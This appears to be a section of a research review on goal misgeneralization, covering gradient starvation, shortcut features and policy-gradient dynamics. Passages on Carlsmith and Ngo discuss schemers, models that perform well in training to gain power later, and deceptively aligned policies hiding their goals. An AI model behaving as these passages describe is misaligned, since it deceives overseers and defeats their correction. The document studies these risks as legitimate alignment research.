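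A network that sorts examples into two classes is usually trained on cross-entropy loss. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's output, counted as positive when it favours the right answer. How strongly the example pushes on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer. In an untrained network, m is near 0 and this factor is about 0.5. When m reaches 5, the factor is 0.0067, so the push is about 75 times weaker.

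Suppose two features are both always right, one of size 5 and one of size 1, and each has its own weight in each of two layers. As before, each feature's strength grows in proportion to its current strength, but now the shared push also multiplies both growth rates. If both strengths start at 0.001, the large feature reaches 1 when the small one has reached only 0.004. The output is then about 5, nearly all of it from the large feature. By the time the output has doubled to 10, the push is 11,000 times weaker than at the start, and the small feature has reached only 0.0046. In principle the network is still learning the small feature, but no realistic amount of training would be enough to learn it fully.

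This mechanism does support step 5, because the early feature stays and keeps the alternative from developing. In the first section, the corner goal survived when no levels distinguished it from the intended goal, because the reward supplied no gradient against it. With gradient starvation, the network may also get almost no gradient towards the alternative.

The term first appeared in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a class of examples that all contained one feature while only some contained a second. The common feature slowed the learning of the rare one. Pezeshki and colleagues gave a more visual demonstration with points in a plane. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes, using two versions of the data that differed by a slight shift. When a straight line could separate the classes, the network learned to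 use only the horizontal position. When no straight line could, it used both coordinates. In the first version, longer training, several kinds of regularisation, the Adam optimiser and a different architecture all failed to make the network use the vertical position.

The slight shift matters because it determines whether the network still makes mistakes after learning the easy feature. In the two-class arithmetic, suppose the network uses only the shortcut, which is wrong on a share ε of the training examples. Its output grows until the push from the examples the shortcut gets right balances the push from those it gets wrong. The average push towards a core feature that is always right is then 2ε(1 − ε), compared with 0.5 at the start of training. The push settles at 19% of its initial value if the shortcut fails on 5% of examples, settles at 4% if it fails on 1%, and goes to zero if it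 never fails.

A shortcut with exceptions therefore cannot completely remove the gradient towards learning the core feature. That gradient persists until the network has learned the core feature or found another way to get the exceptions right, such as memorising them.

### Digits next to cars and trucks

The best-known demonstration of a network ignoring a useful feature uses Shah and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR dataset. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs zeros with cars and the other pairs ones with trucks, so either the digit or the photograph alone determines the label perfectly.

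To find out which half of the image a network relied on, the researchers scrambled one half of the test images so that it no longer matched the label. They ran similar tests on synthetic data, where they could count exactly how many linear pieces were needed to separate the classes using each feature. In one dataset, a single straight line could separate the classes using one feature, while the classes alternated in five bands along each of several others. Scrambling the straight-line feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance. Scrambling all the others at once had no effect, and adding more of the complicated features did not change the result.

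On MNIST-CIFAR, several types of network relied on the digit alone, and larger models, regularisation and ensembles did not prevent this. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test. Accuracy fell to about 48% when the digits were random and stayed at about 99.9% when the photographs were random. The paper's proposed training penalty, intended to favour simple functions, left these numbers almost unchanged.

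*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tests what had for some years been the natural interpretation, that the networks had not learned the photographs at all. Yunis first confirmed the old result with a small four-layer network. When he swapped the digits between classes, the network got nearly every image wrong, and when he swapped the photographs, its answers did not change. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input, to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks combined. The probe was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

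Information about the photographs was still present in the networks, but this result doesn't show that training put it there. Even a network with random weights passes on much of the information in its input, and a linear classifier trained directly on the photographs' pixels gets about 69% right. Yunis does not report probing untrained networks. He also warns that the accuracies are probably high because the probe is so large that its capacity is close to the original network's.

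Whether a network relies on a feature is thus a separate question from whether the feature can be decoded from its activity. Researchers can test reliance by swapping or scrambling part of the input, and decodability with a probe. To tell whether the network learned the feature, they also need to compare the probe's accuracy before and after the network is trained. The bright-pixel experiment in the previous section showed the same split between decodability and reliance.

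The persistence claim is about which feature the network relies on, because a mouse that heads for the corner has a proxy goal even if a probe could find the cheese's position in its network. Whether a probe can find that position still matters for later training, because a network that already represents the cheese has less left to learn if the reward changes.

Yunis also forced networks to use the photographs. After training one network, he found the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix except the last, then trained a new network from scratch with those directions blocked. He repeated this for up to 50 rounds, blocking three more directions each time. In the late rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors on more than 60% of images, so networks could learn the photographs once the digits were hard enough to use. The networks from those rounds also did worse on ordinary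 test images. The probe's accuracy rose to 69.3%, although the reported variation of 3.9 percentage points is nearly as large as the rise.

He ran the same dataset with the Muon optimiser. Muon learns strong and weak patterns together in linear networks, but here the easiest feature still took over, and the network did not learn to use the photographs at all. The linear theory treats each feature as a single pattern, while telling cars from trucks probably takes many patterns and several layers.

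### Shortcuts with exceptions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied data in which the shortcut holds for most examples but not all. In several of their image datasets, a shortcut such as a digit's colour or the water behind a bird is right 95% of the time. They proved that a linear network learns the shortcut faster, and that the shortcut can still have more influence on the output after the network has converged.

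The formula for the second result shows when this happens. Suppose the examples form clusters whose centres lie in unrelated directions, each at distance 1 from zero. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples, the fully trained network gives its direction a weight of π/(V + π), where V is the average spread within the clusters. When V is 0.1, a cluster containing 95% of the examples gets a weight of 0.90 and one containing 5% gets 0.33. When V is 0.001, the weights are 0.999 and 0.98, so the shortcut has almost no advantage.

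This form of persistence does not depend on the order of learning. The formula describes the best fit a linear network can achieve on the data, so even a network that learned the rare cluster first would end up with the same weights. A shortcut in a converged network is therefore evidence for step 5 only if we can rule out this explanation.

Lim and colleagues also mention a reason exceptions in the training data may help less than expected from the gradient arithmetic. A network can reach almost zero error on the exceptions it has seen and still get new ones wrong. Its training error then looks the same as that of a network that has learned the core feature.

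### More data can displace the shortcut

How many examples are needed before a network gives up the shortcut? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as a search for the shortest way to write down the training labels. A complete description has to include the model itself, plus whatever extra information corrects the model's mistakes. For a model p and N training examples, the cost in bits is

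L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example caused by its imperfect predictions. The first term is paid once, while the second grows with the dataset. A simple shortcut is the cheapest choice when there is little data. A more complex and more accurate feature becomes cheaper once its better predictions have paid for its longer description.

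Suppose a colour shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, digit shape takes 1,000, and shape is always right. If colour is right 95% of the time, it needs 0.286 extra bits per example to encode the exceptions, and shape becomes the better choice after about 3,100 examples. If colour is right 99% of the time, it needs 0.081 extra bits per example, and shape becomes better after about 11,100. If colour is always right, it needs no extra bits, and no amount of data makes shape the better choice.

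Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and colour was a simple but imperfect guide. They estimated L for each feature by training networks on data where only that feature predicted the label, then adding up the excess error on new examples as the training set grew. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. Simplicity in this sense is closer to availability than to the length of the feature's description in words.

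They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of different sizes. As the theory predicted, networks with little data relied on colour and networks with more data relied on shape. The shift to shape took less data when colour was less reliable. The networks shifted gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for the shift had a correlation of 0.976.

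Another set of experiments made the intended feature, the digit's shape, simpler than the proxy. The proxy was a watermark on the edge of each image, drawn from a bank of patterns. It predicted the label better than shape did, but the network had to memorise the bank to use it. Networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. With still more data, they relied on the watermark instead, and a larger bank delayed the change. More data can therefore shift a network's reliance away from the intended feature when that feature is the simpler one. Step 4 assumes that the proxy is usually simpler, but if it isn't, displacement of the early feature makes the outcome worse.

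The main limitation for step 5 is that separate networks were trained from scratch on different amounts of data, so no single network was observed to learn colour and later replace it with shape. The results show that the final feature can be predicted from the data and the complexity of each feature, without knowing which feature was learned first. This is expected if path dependence is low, but testing whether a network replaces the shortcut would require tracking which feature it relies on throughout one training run.

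### When the core feature is too hard to learn

Exceptions push a network towards the core feature, but the network also has to be able to learn it. Paren tested this with features that each had their own string of bits. A feature's value was the parity of a hidden half of its bits. Longer strings made a feature less available. Paren reduced a feature's predictivity by making it disagree with the label on a chosen share of examples. He compared a transformer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers.

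With a single, perfectly predictive feature, the MLP reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer also learned 16-bit parities from 8,000 examples, but with a fixed number of updates it got worse when given more data. On 18-bit parities, it memorised a training set of 2,400 examples, reaching 99% accuracy on those and 54% on new ones. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set in the time allowed. When Paren increased the number of updates in proportion to the data, the transformer learned the 18-bit parity perfectly from 80,000 examples.

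The most relevant test combined five weak features with one strong one. Each weak feature was short and right only 60% of the time, while the strong feature was always right and varied in length. With 8,000 examples, both architectures reached about 99.9% training accuracy, but they mostly failed to use the strong feature once it was 10 bits or longer. They had memorised enough of the data to leave little error for the strong feature to reduce. When the weak features were only 2 bits long, both networks failed only when the strong feature reached 14 bits.

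Paren then replaced the fixed dataset with an endless supply of new examples, which the networks could not memorise. The MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse than before and failed to learn the strong feature at all when that feature was long. Across his experiments, transformers handled unreliable features better, while MLPs were better at learning long parities when they had enough data. Preventing memorisation is therefore not always enough to displace an easy feature, because a network may fail to find the harder one.

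The comparison between architectures is loose because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP at the same width setting, and the two also differed in learning rate, regularisation and input format. In a simpler test with two features, both networks learned to use the better feature whenever they had at least 80,000 examples.

### How much a trained network depends on its early state

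A feature learned early could also last because training never moves the network far from where it was. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect by varying the scale of the random starting weights in a nine-layer image network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using SGD with a low learning rate. Every run fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, depending on the starting scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged.

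With Adam or Muon and the same learning rate, the gap was 4 to 5 percentage points. It vanished with SGD and standard, well-tuned settings, including a higher learning rate and weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. So whether a network's starting point still matters at the end of training depends on the whole training procedure, and fitting the training data is not enough to erase its effect.

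Das and colleagues varied starting weights, not features learned early, so their results bear only indirectly on step 5. If the same forces that erase the starting scale also erode early features, then developers' usual procedures would make persistence less likely than low-rate SGD would. No study described here has tested this. Regularisation and Adam did not help in the experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues, which suggests that these procedures would not reduce the persistence of a shortcut that is always right.

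### Which case each finding covers

The experiments with labelled examples split according to how often the shortcut was right in training.

| Work | How often the shortcut was right | What the trained network used |
|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues, separable points | Always | The easier coordinate only |
| Shah and colleagues and Yunis, MNIST-CIFAR | Always | The digit only, in ordinary training |
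| Lim and colleagues | Usually 95% | Both features, with too much weight on the shortcut |
| Hermann and colleagues, synthetic data | 90% or less | Both features, with too much weight on the shortcut if it was highly available |
| Marty and colleagues, colour and shape | Less than always, at varying rates | Colour with little data, shape with more |
| Paren, five weak features and one strong | 60% for each weak feature | The strong feature only if it was short enough |

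The evidence supports step 5 well when the shortcut is always right, as in mazes that always have the cheese in the corner. The network keeps the first feature it learns, and starvation explains why a second one barely develops.

A network won't necessarily keep a shortcut that has exceptions just because it learned the shortcut first. The shortcut tends to survive when exceptions are rare, when the dataset is small enough to memorise, or when the core feature is hard for that particular network to learn. A mouse trained on a fixed set of a few hundred mazes might memorise the routes in the few where the cheese isn't in the corner, and run to the corner in every new maze. If it gets a new maze each time, it can't memorise the routes, and whether it learns to find the cheese then depends on how hard the cheese is to find.

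## Is a goal a feature?

The learning-order results are about features. A feature is a function of a single input, and its influence on training depends on the data. Step 2 of the argument assumes that goals behave the same way.

Whether findings about the order of feature learning apply to goals depends on what a goal is, and researchers use at least four accounts. A goal may be a property of the objects an agent approaches, the reward function that best fits its behaviour, an objective it uses to compare plans, or a pointer to a concept it already has. What it means for a goal to be "learned first" differs between these accounts.

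### A property that attracts the agent

On the simplest account, an agent has the goal "red" if it moves towards red things. Brown and Young measured this kind of goal in their two-object mazes by giving each object a single score for each agent. The difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent will choose the higher-scoring one, which is 73% of the time for a difference of 1 and 88% for a difference of 2.

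The test used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape the agents had never seen in training. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this regularity, because the reward never depended on a choice between two unfamiliar objects.

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. They represented the agent with a few numbers that determine which object it prefers, and adjusted the numbers by gradient ascent on the chance of reaching the training target. The simulation leaves out the network's weights, but it predicted preferences well, even for types of training sequence that they had not used to fit it.

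This is the best case for treating goals as features. If a few object properties steer a policy, and the value of each property grows under gradient updates, then the regularities of feature learning could apply to those properties. But the only way to earn reward in these mazes is to reach an object, so any competent agent will look as if object properties steer it. The result therefore doesn't show whether goals in richer environments are like this.

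"Learned first" has a clear meaning on this account. Researchers can save copies of the network during training, offer each copy pairs of objects that differ in one property, and find the earliest copy whose choices depend on that property.

The theorems need some adjustment before they apply, because a feature affects learning only if it covaries with the correct action. If a red object is on the left as often as on the right, "a red object is present" has zero covariance with "go left". The useful feature is "there is a red object on the left", and the network needs a similar feature for every other location, as well as a way to turn a location into a move.

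A network can learn to reach the top-left corner of an open room without using its input, because moving up and left always leads there. This may be why the policy that Elliott and colleagues trained in a cheese maze began by moving up and left. The example also supports step 4, but only for proxies with a fixed position. A proxy such as "red" lacks this advantage when the red object moves around.

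### Goals, habits and combinations

An agent with a red detector wired to its legs may not be pursuing a goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) highlights two properties of goals that a detector lacks. Goals control behaviour rationally, directing it towards whatever makes the goal more likely to be achieved. They also combine systematically with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. Abel and Ho don't offer these properties as a strict definition, but both are problems for step 2.

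Psychologists use the first property to tell goals from habits. They change an outcome after training, for instance by moving the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old place after very little further training, they take that as evidence that it had a goal. If it keeps going, it may only have had a habit. A detector for the old place could guide the rat's behavior in both cases.

By this test, a mouse that runs to an empty corner seems to be acting out of habit. But the corner may still be its goal, since every maze is different and the mouse has to find a new route each time. To find out, we would have to make the corner itself unrewarding and see how much more training the mouse needs before it stops going there.

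The second property conflicts with how features combine. In a linear network, each learned pattern adds its own contribution to the output. Abel and Ho use the example of a rat to show that optimal behaviours don't combine this way. In one situation, the rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and in another it wants the big piece and a small pink one. If the small pieces lie on opposite sides of the direct path to the big one, averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big piece, and it misses both small ones. A rat that wanted all three would collect both small pieces on the way.

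Brown and Young's scores avoid this problem because they describe what the agent values without specifying its moves. So goals might be additive like features if another part of the network turns values into sensible routes. A theory of learning order would then have to cover that part too.

### The reward function that fits the behaviour

A goal can also be something an observer infers. Langosco and colleagues define an agent's behavioural objective as the reward function it appears to optimise. Their definition compares two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes. On one, the agent is pursuing some reward function R and favours paths that score well under it. On the other, it is a mere device d, a fixed rule for choosing actions. Each explanation starts with prior probabilities, written η, and gives the path a probability:

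p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment while its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition does not formally define "low reward". Given a path τ, Bayes' rule gives each candidate objective R a probability proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

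A common choice makes p(τ | R) proportional to e raised to the path's reward. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 3, and the mouse can take one path to the corner or another to the cheese. The corner path then has probability 0.95 under the corner objective and 0.05 under the cheese objective. If the observer starts with even odds, one run to the corner shifts them to about 20 to 1 in favour of the corner objective. When the cheese is in the corner, the path has the same probability under both objectives, so the odds don't change however many such mazes the observer sees.

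An observer can therefore tell which objective came first only by testing copies of the network saved during training on levels where the candidate objectives lead to different behaviour, and the answer depends on which candidates the observer considers. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a platform game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent ran right even when the coin was elsewhere. Both "move right" and "move to a tall wall that faces left" explained this, and they needed further experiments to favour the first.

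Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler measure. They scored each policy on distinguishing levels with the proxy's own reward function, which they never used in training. The scores indicated that policies that did badly on the intended goal could still pursue the proxy, so incompetence didn't explain the failure. Repeating this measurement throughout training would show when the proxy appears.

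The theorems about features don't apply directly to a behavioural objective, because it summarises a whole policy. No weight or internal signal has to correspond to it, so it has no strength for the data to determine. Two networks might share the objective "collect the yellow line" even though one detects yellow and the other detects lines. Early in training, when a policy moves almost at random, describing it as a device may explain its paths at least as well as any objective does. A network can therefore learn many features before it has a goal in this sense.

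The usual kind of reward function can't capture some behaviour. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the most recent experience. According to Abel and Ho, Abel and other colleagues (2021) proved that these rewards can't express every way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

Suppose a mouse turns left or right in each of two rooms, and its designers accept any mouse that turns the same way both times. If each turn is rewarded separately, the total reward for left-left plus the total for right-right equals the total for left-right plus the total for right-left, because each pair of routes includes each possible turn exactly once. So the two acceptable routes can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. A mouse could easily learn to turn consistently, but a function of a single input can't capture consistency, because it is a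 relation between situations.

### An objective inside a planner

Ngo and colleagues define a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, which learns three separate models. One represents the current state of the environment, one predicts how actions will change it, and the third, which serves as the goal, predicts the reward in each state. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the most promising sequences.

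Step 2 fits this design well, because PlaNet's reward model learns from labelled examples, which are states paired with the rewards they produced. If the cheese is nearly always in the corner, the model may learn to predict reward from position before it learns to predict reward from the cheese, and the planner will then steer for the corner. We could check this even before the planner plans well, by showing the reward model states where the cheese is away from the corner. However, the theorems assume a fixed input, while the reward model's input is PlaNet's learned summary of the state, which changes during training.

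If the reward model is systematically biased, a better planner would not correct the bias. Ngo and colleagues note that improving the model of how actions change the world could then make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Many agents have no separate reward model, only a single network that maps observations directly to actions. Such a network could still represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly, and Ngo and colleagues cite partial evidence that these components can emerge. In a simple car-racing game, for example, agents trained without any model of the environment learned to predict the outcomes of their actions as a by-product. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much implicit planning existing systems do.

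"Learned first" is ambiguous for these networks, because a network might represent the cheese long before it plans anything, and might plan for some time before the cheese affects its plans. An objective has no effect on behaviour until the network plans towards it, and planning brings no reward without an objective. The two layers of a linear network depend on each other in a similar way. By analogy, the first objective the network acquires would be one that increases reward while its planning is still weak. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar dependency argument, but no theorem covers networks of this kind.

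A simple objective can be a good stand-in for the intended one. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions, such as "follow instructions", may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English". If developers want instructions followed in any language, a bias towards simplicity would help them.

### A pointer to a concept

A network may have a concept of something before it begins to pursue it. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, describes agents that build plans out of concepts in their model of the world. Each plan has a valence, a measure of how good it seems. Such an agent acquires a goal by attaching a positive valence to a concept it already has. Other writers call the goal a pointer to the concept.

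This changes which goals are easy to learn. Suppose a robot faces a cup and a book, one on its left and one on its right, and has to hand over the one the user asks for. The input m is +1 if the user asks for the cup and −1 for the book. The input o is +1 if the cup is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The correct answer, +1 for left and −1 for right, is m × o. A third input records which side the red object is on, and that object is the correct one 95% of the time.

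The red input has a covariance of 0.9 with the correct answer. Both m and o have a covariance of 0, because either one alone leaves the answer at fifty-fifty. They predict the answer only through their product. When the robot's network is trained from scratch with small weights, gradient descent therefore has a strong signal towards "red object" and at first none towards "object the user wants".

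Now suppose the network learned to understand requests in earlier training and already computes m × o internally. This concept has a covariance of 1 with the correct answer, slightly more than red has.

| Covariance with the correct answer | Red object | Object the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| From the raw inputs | 0.9 | 0 |
| From existing concepts of equal size | 0.9 | 1 |
| From existing concepts, with red represented five times as strongly | 4.5 | 1 |

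The two goals are very different as functions of the input, but as pointers they are nearly equivalent, with a slight advantage for the intended goal. Red regains its advantage only if the network represents it more strongly than it represents what the user wants. So step 4 would have to claim that proxies are usually more available inside the network, which is different from claiming that they are easier to compute from pixels. Which concepts a pretrained language model already has therefore matters for the whole argument.

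A theorem can apply here in a limited form. If earlier training has fixed the concepts, learning how much to value each one is a single-layer problem, which theorists understand well. To measure the order in which the network learns to value the concepts, researchers could first check which ones it represents before reward training. They could then alter each concept's internal representation at intervals during that training to find out when the robot's choices begin to depend on it.

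The example also leaves out the possibility that a network can recognise that the user wants the cup on the table but cannot predict whether the user will want the result of a long plan.

### How much a simpler goal saves

Some writers argue that training favours proxy or power-seeking goals because they are simpler than what the designers intended. The distinction between a concept and a pointer to it matters here because it limits how much simpler a model can become by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith examined this advantage when he asked whether training favours schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Many goals could motivate scheming, so training can select the simplest of them, whereas the intended goal is fixed.

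Carlsmith distinguishes two useful meanings of "simple". An algorithm may be simple because a short program can express it, which is Hubinger's sense, or because the network needs few parameters to encode it. He mostly uses the second, because it doesn't depend on the choice of programming language and because training definitely has to allocate parameters. He rejects a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand", because it makes the claim that training favours simple goals true by definition.

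In his toy analysis, Hubinger treats a model's complexity as the sum of the complexities of its world model, planning procedure and goal, and assumes that only the goal differs between models. Carlsmith adopts this analysis for the sake of argument, though he suspects that a schemer would need extra parameters to reason about things like when to defect.

His first estimate counts all the parameters a concept takes up. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to at least 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters on average. If a schemer's goal needed only one parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

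Even this overstates how many parameters the schemer saves, because it also needs the concept of honesty to understand what its trainers want and appear to provide it. The comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to pursue a concept that the model already has. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has learned both concepts, it's hard to see why pursuing one should take many more parameters than pursuing the other.

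Pointers themselves may differ in length. Carlsmith imagines an internal database in which pleasure is the 15th entry and wabi-sabi the 125,355th, so a pointer to the first takes about 4 bits and a pointer to the second about 17. To bound such differences, he supposes that the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion, which 50-bit labels are enough to tell apart. At one parameter per bit, the simplest scheming goal would take at most about 50 fewer parameters than an intended goal of average pointer length, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He calls the database a toy and doubts that we should rely on it.

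Whether a saving this small matters depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most compelling is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other uses that earn reward. If so, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion can hardly make a difference.

But he also mentions evidence that randomly initialised networks are more likely to implement simple functions, and a related theoretical result, the Levin bound. Under this bound, a function's probability falls off at least as fast as 2 to the power −K, up to a constant, where K is the length of the function's shortest description. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, a 13-bit difference would favour the 15th entry over the 125,355th by about 8,400 to 1, however large the network was. But the constant could easily be bigger than 13 bits, and one summary of the result struck Carlsmith as "fairly vacuous".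 So we can't dismiss small savings just because the model is large, but nobody has shown that training is this sensitive to them.

Carlsmith points out an odd prediction of the simplicity argument. If training selects strongly for simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal available. He is sceptical. Most stories about scheming involve goals connected to the training task, perhaps because whatever is prominent in training becomes easier to point to. But the intended goal and the reward are prominent in training too, so they would become easier to point to as well. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than non-schemers, other things being equal, but that the difference may be quite small.

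The more important limitation for the order claim is that this analysis compares finished models. The length of a pointer doesn't determine the gradient towards it. In the robot example, the pointers to "red object" and "object the user wants" are about the same length, and the order in which the network learned them depended on how often each feature agreed with the correct answer and how strongly the network represented it.

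### Would simplicity favour wanting reward?

One concept a capable network might point to is reward itself. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes on the AI Alignment Forum, Ngo gives a simplicity argument for this goal and a reason to think it would be hard to learn.

The simplicity argument concerns a deceptively aligned policy, which behaves well in training only to protect some other goal, such as making paperclips. Many other goals would lead to the same good behaviour, so if "make staples" were simpler to represent, penalties on the size of the weights should gradually turn the paperclip goal into the staple goal. Removing the hidden goal may be simpler still. The policy reasons from "I want paperclips" to "I should get high reward" to good behaviour, and training could remove the first step. A policy that had to act aligned for long enough might therefore become aligned.

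One commenter doubted that the designers' reward function would be the simplest goal. Writing it out in the weights would be complicated, so the policy would need a pointer to it, and a pointer might be no simpler than a very simple misaligned goal. The pointer would be simple if the weights already contained a representation of the reward function. If the network instead works out what earns reward each time, there might be nothing fixed to point to. Another commenter, SoerenMind, noted that a policy with a hidden goal and the ability to plan doesn't have to store "I should get high reward", because it can derive it. Deleting the hidden goal could then make the policy's description longer. SoerenMind also suggested that goals built from existing concepts might all be simple enough to be stable.

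Ngo replied that even a small penalty adds up over many updates, and that a model with a hidden goal uses computation in every episode to work out why it should behave well. Alex Turner questioned whether penalties on the weights would cause the drift. The weights can drift from one goal to the other only if there is a path of small changes between them along which reward stays high, and Ngo assumes that such a path exists.

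In another note, Ngo objects to arguments about deception that rely on simplicity. He expects the difference between an aligned and a deceptive system to be a tiny share of the system's total complexity, which would make that difference hard to remove by regularisation. This is difficult to reconcile with his claim that small penalties add up.

His case that reward is a hard goal to learn relies on availability. He argues that reward is an abstract concept, not closely related to what a policy directly observes. A policy might eventually learn to pursue it, but would more likely first learn to pursue concrete things that lead to it, just as humans care mostly about things in the world and very little about the brain signals that reinforce their behaviour.

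Paul Christiano disagreed. He saw no reason to call reward remote, because it is one of the kinds of data that training uses and many reinforcement learning methods explicitly train a network to predict it. He also thought the comparison with humans was very weak evidence, because evolution selected people to care about the real world and gave them much besides reinforcement learning. If humans would have an 80% chance of caring about the real world even when reinforcement learning usually produces agents that care about reward, then observing that they do care about the real world shifts the odds against reinforcement learning usually producing such agents by a factor of at most 1.25. Ajeya Cotra thought there was about a 50% chance that a model would come to care about some version of reward. She found it natural to imagine an AI system asking how much reward an episode would get if its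 trainers sampled that episode for training.

Neither side measured how strongly a network represents "what will be rewarded" relative to the concrete things that usually earn reward. On the pointer account, that relative strength would largely determine which goal the network acquires first.

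## Does the order hold when training is driven by reward?

Step 3 of the argument extends the order of learning from training on labelled examples to training on reward. The two differ even in the simplest case, a single choice between a right action and a wrong one.

### One choice, with a label and with a reward

Suppose a network outputs a number z and takes the right action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Increasing z raises p at a rate of p(1 − p).

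With labels and the cross-entropy loss, the gradient is 1 − p, the probability the network gives to the wrong action, as in the earlier arithmetic on gradient starvation. If training instead maximises expected reward, and the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the expected reward is p, so the gradient is p(1 − p).

The extra factor of p appears because a policy gradient can reinforce the right action only after the network tries it. With probability p the network does so, receives the reward and gets the same update that a label would have given. Otherwise the reward is 0 and the weights don't change. A label gives that update every time, even when the network would have chosen wrongly.

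At p = 0.01, the gradient is 0.99 with a label and 0.0099 with a reward, a hundred times smaller. At p = 0.99, the two are almost equal. A penalty of 1 for the wrong action only doubles the reward gradient, because the expected reward changes from p to 2p − 1. The table gives the time a network takes to reach p = 0.5 if training adjusts z directly and continuously.

| Starting probability of the right action | Time with labels | Time with reward |
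|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 108.2 |

Suppose an agent has to learn two separate behaviours, one that it already tries 10% of the time and one that it tries 1% of the time. The rarer behaviour depends on a stronger feature, so all its updates are five times as large. With labels, the rarer behaviour reaches 50% at time 1.1, ahead of the more common one at 3.1. With reward, the order reverses even though the features are the same. The more common behaviour reaches 50% at 13.3, and the rarer one at 21.6.

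Signal strength alone therefore doesn't determine the order of learning when training uses reward. We also need to know how often the untrained policy produces each behaviour by chance, which depends on its starting weights, the layout of the environment and how many moves in a row have to be right.

The factor of p also weakens the push away from a proxy that the agent has already learned. Suppose one maze in a hundred is a distinguishing level, and a corner-seeking mouse looks for the cheese in 1% of its attempts there. Averaged over all mazes, the push towards the cheese has a strength of 0.0099 with labels and 0.000099 with reward.

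### When a good-enough action crowds out the best one

With three or more actions, a policy gradient can even make the best action less likely for a while. Suppose a mouse runs to the corner 94% of the time, wanders 5% of the time and searches for the cheese 1% of the time. Running to the corner earns 0.8 on average, wandering earns 0 and searching earns 1, so the mouse's average reward is 0.762.

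A network with several actions usually outputs one number per action and converts these outputs to probabilities with a function called softmax. The gradient on each output is the action's probability times its reward minus the average reward, with the subtraction done first. For the corner plan this is 0.94 × 0.038, or about 0.036. For searching it is 0.01 × 0.238, or about 0.0024. Both outputs rise, but the corner plan's rises 15 times as fast, so the probability of searching falls. The corner plan gets nearly all the reinforcement because it is better than wandering and the mouse uses it so often.

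Mei and Osband (2026) call this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, where a corner is a policy that nearly always takes the same action. Softmax policy gradients eventually converge on the best action, but early progress near a corner can be exponentially slow.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy came close to the best policy within 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it first moved towards a worse action and needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The paper also proves that if all actions start out equally likely, the best one never becomes less likely than it was at the start.

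An untrained policy that picks each action equally often therefore avoids this trap, at least in a single choice, but a policy that has already learned a proxy resembles the bad start. This gives step 5 a mechanism that training on labels lacks, in which early learning causes the persistence by determining what the agent tries next. The mechanism slows the change without preventing it, so how much it matters depends on how long training lasts.

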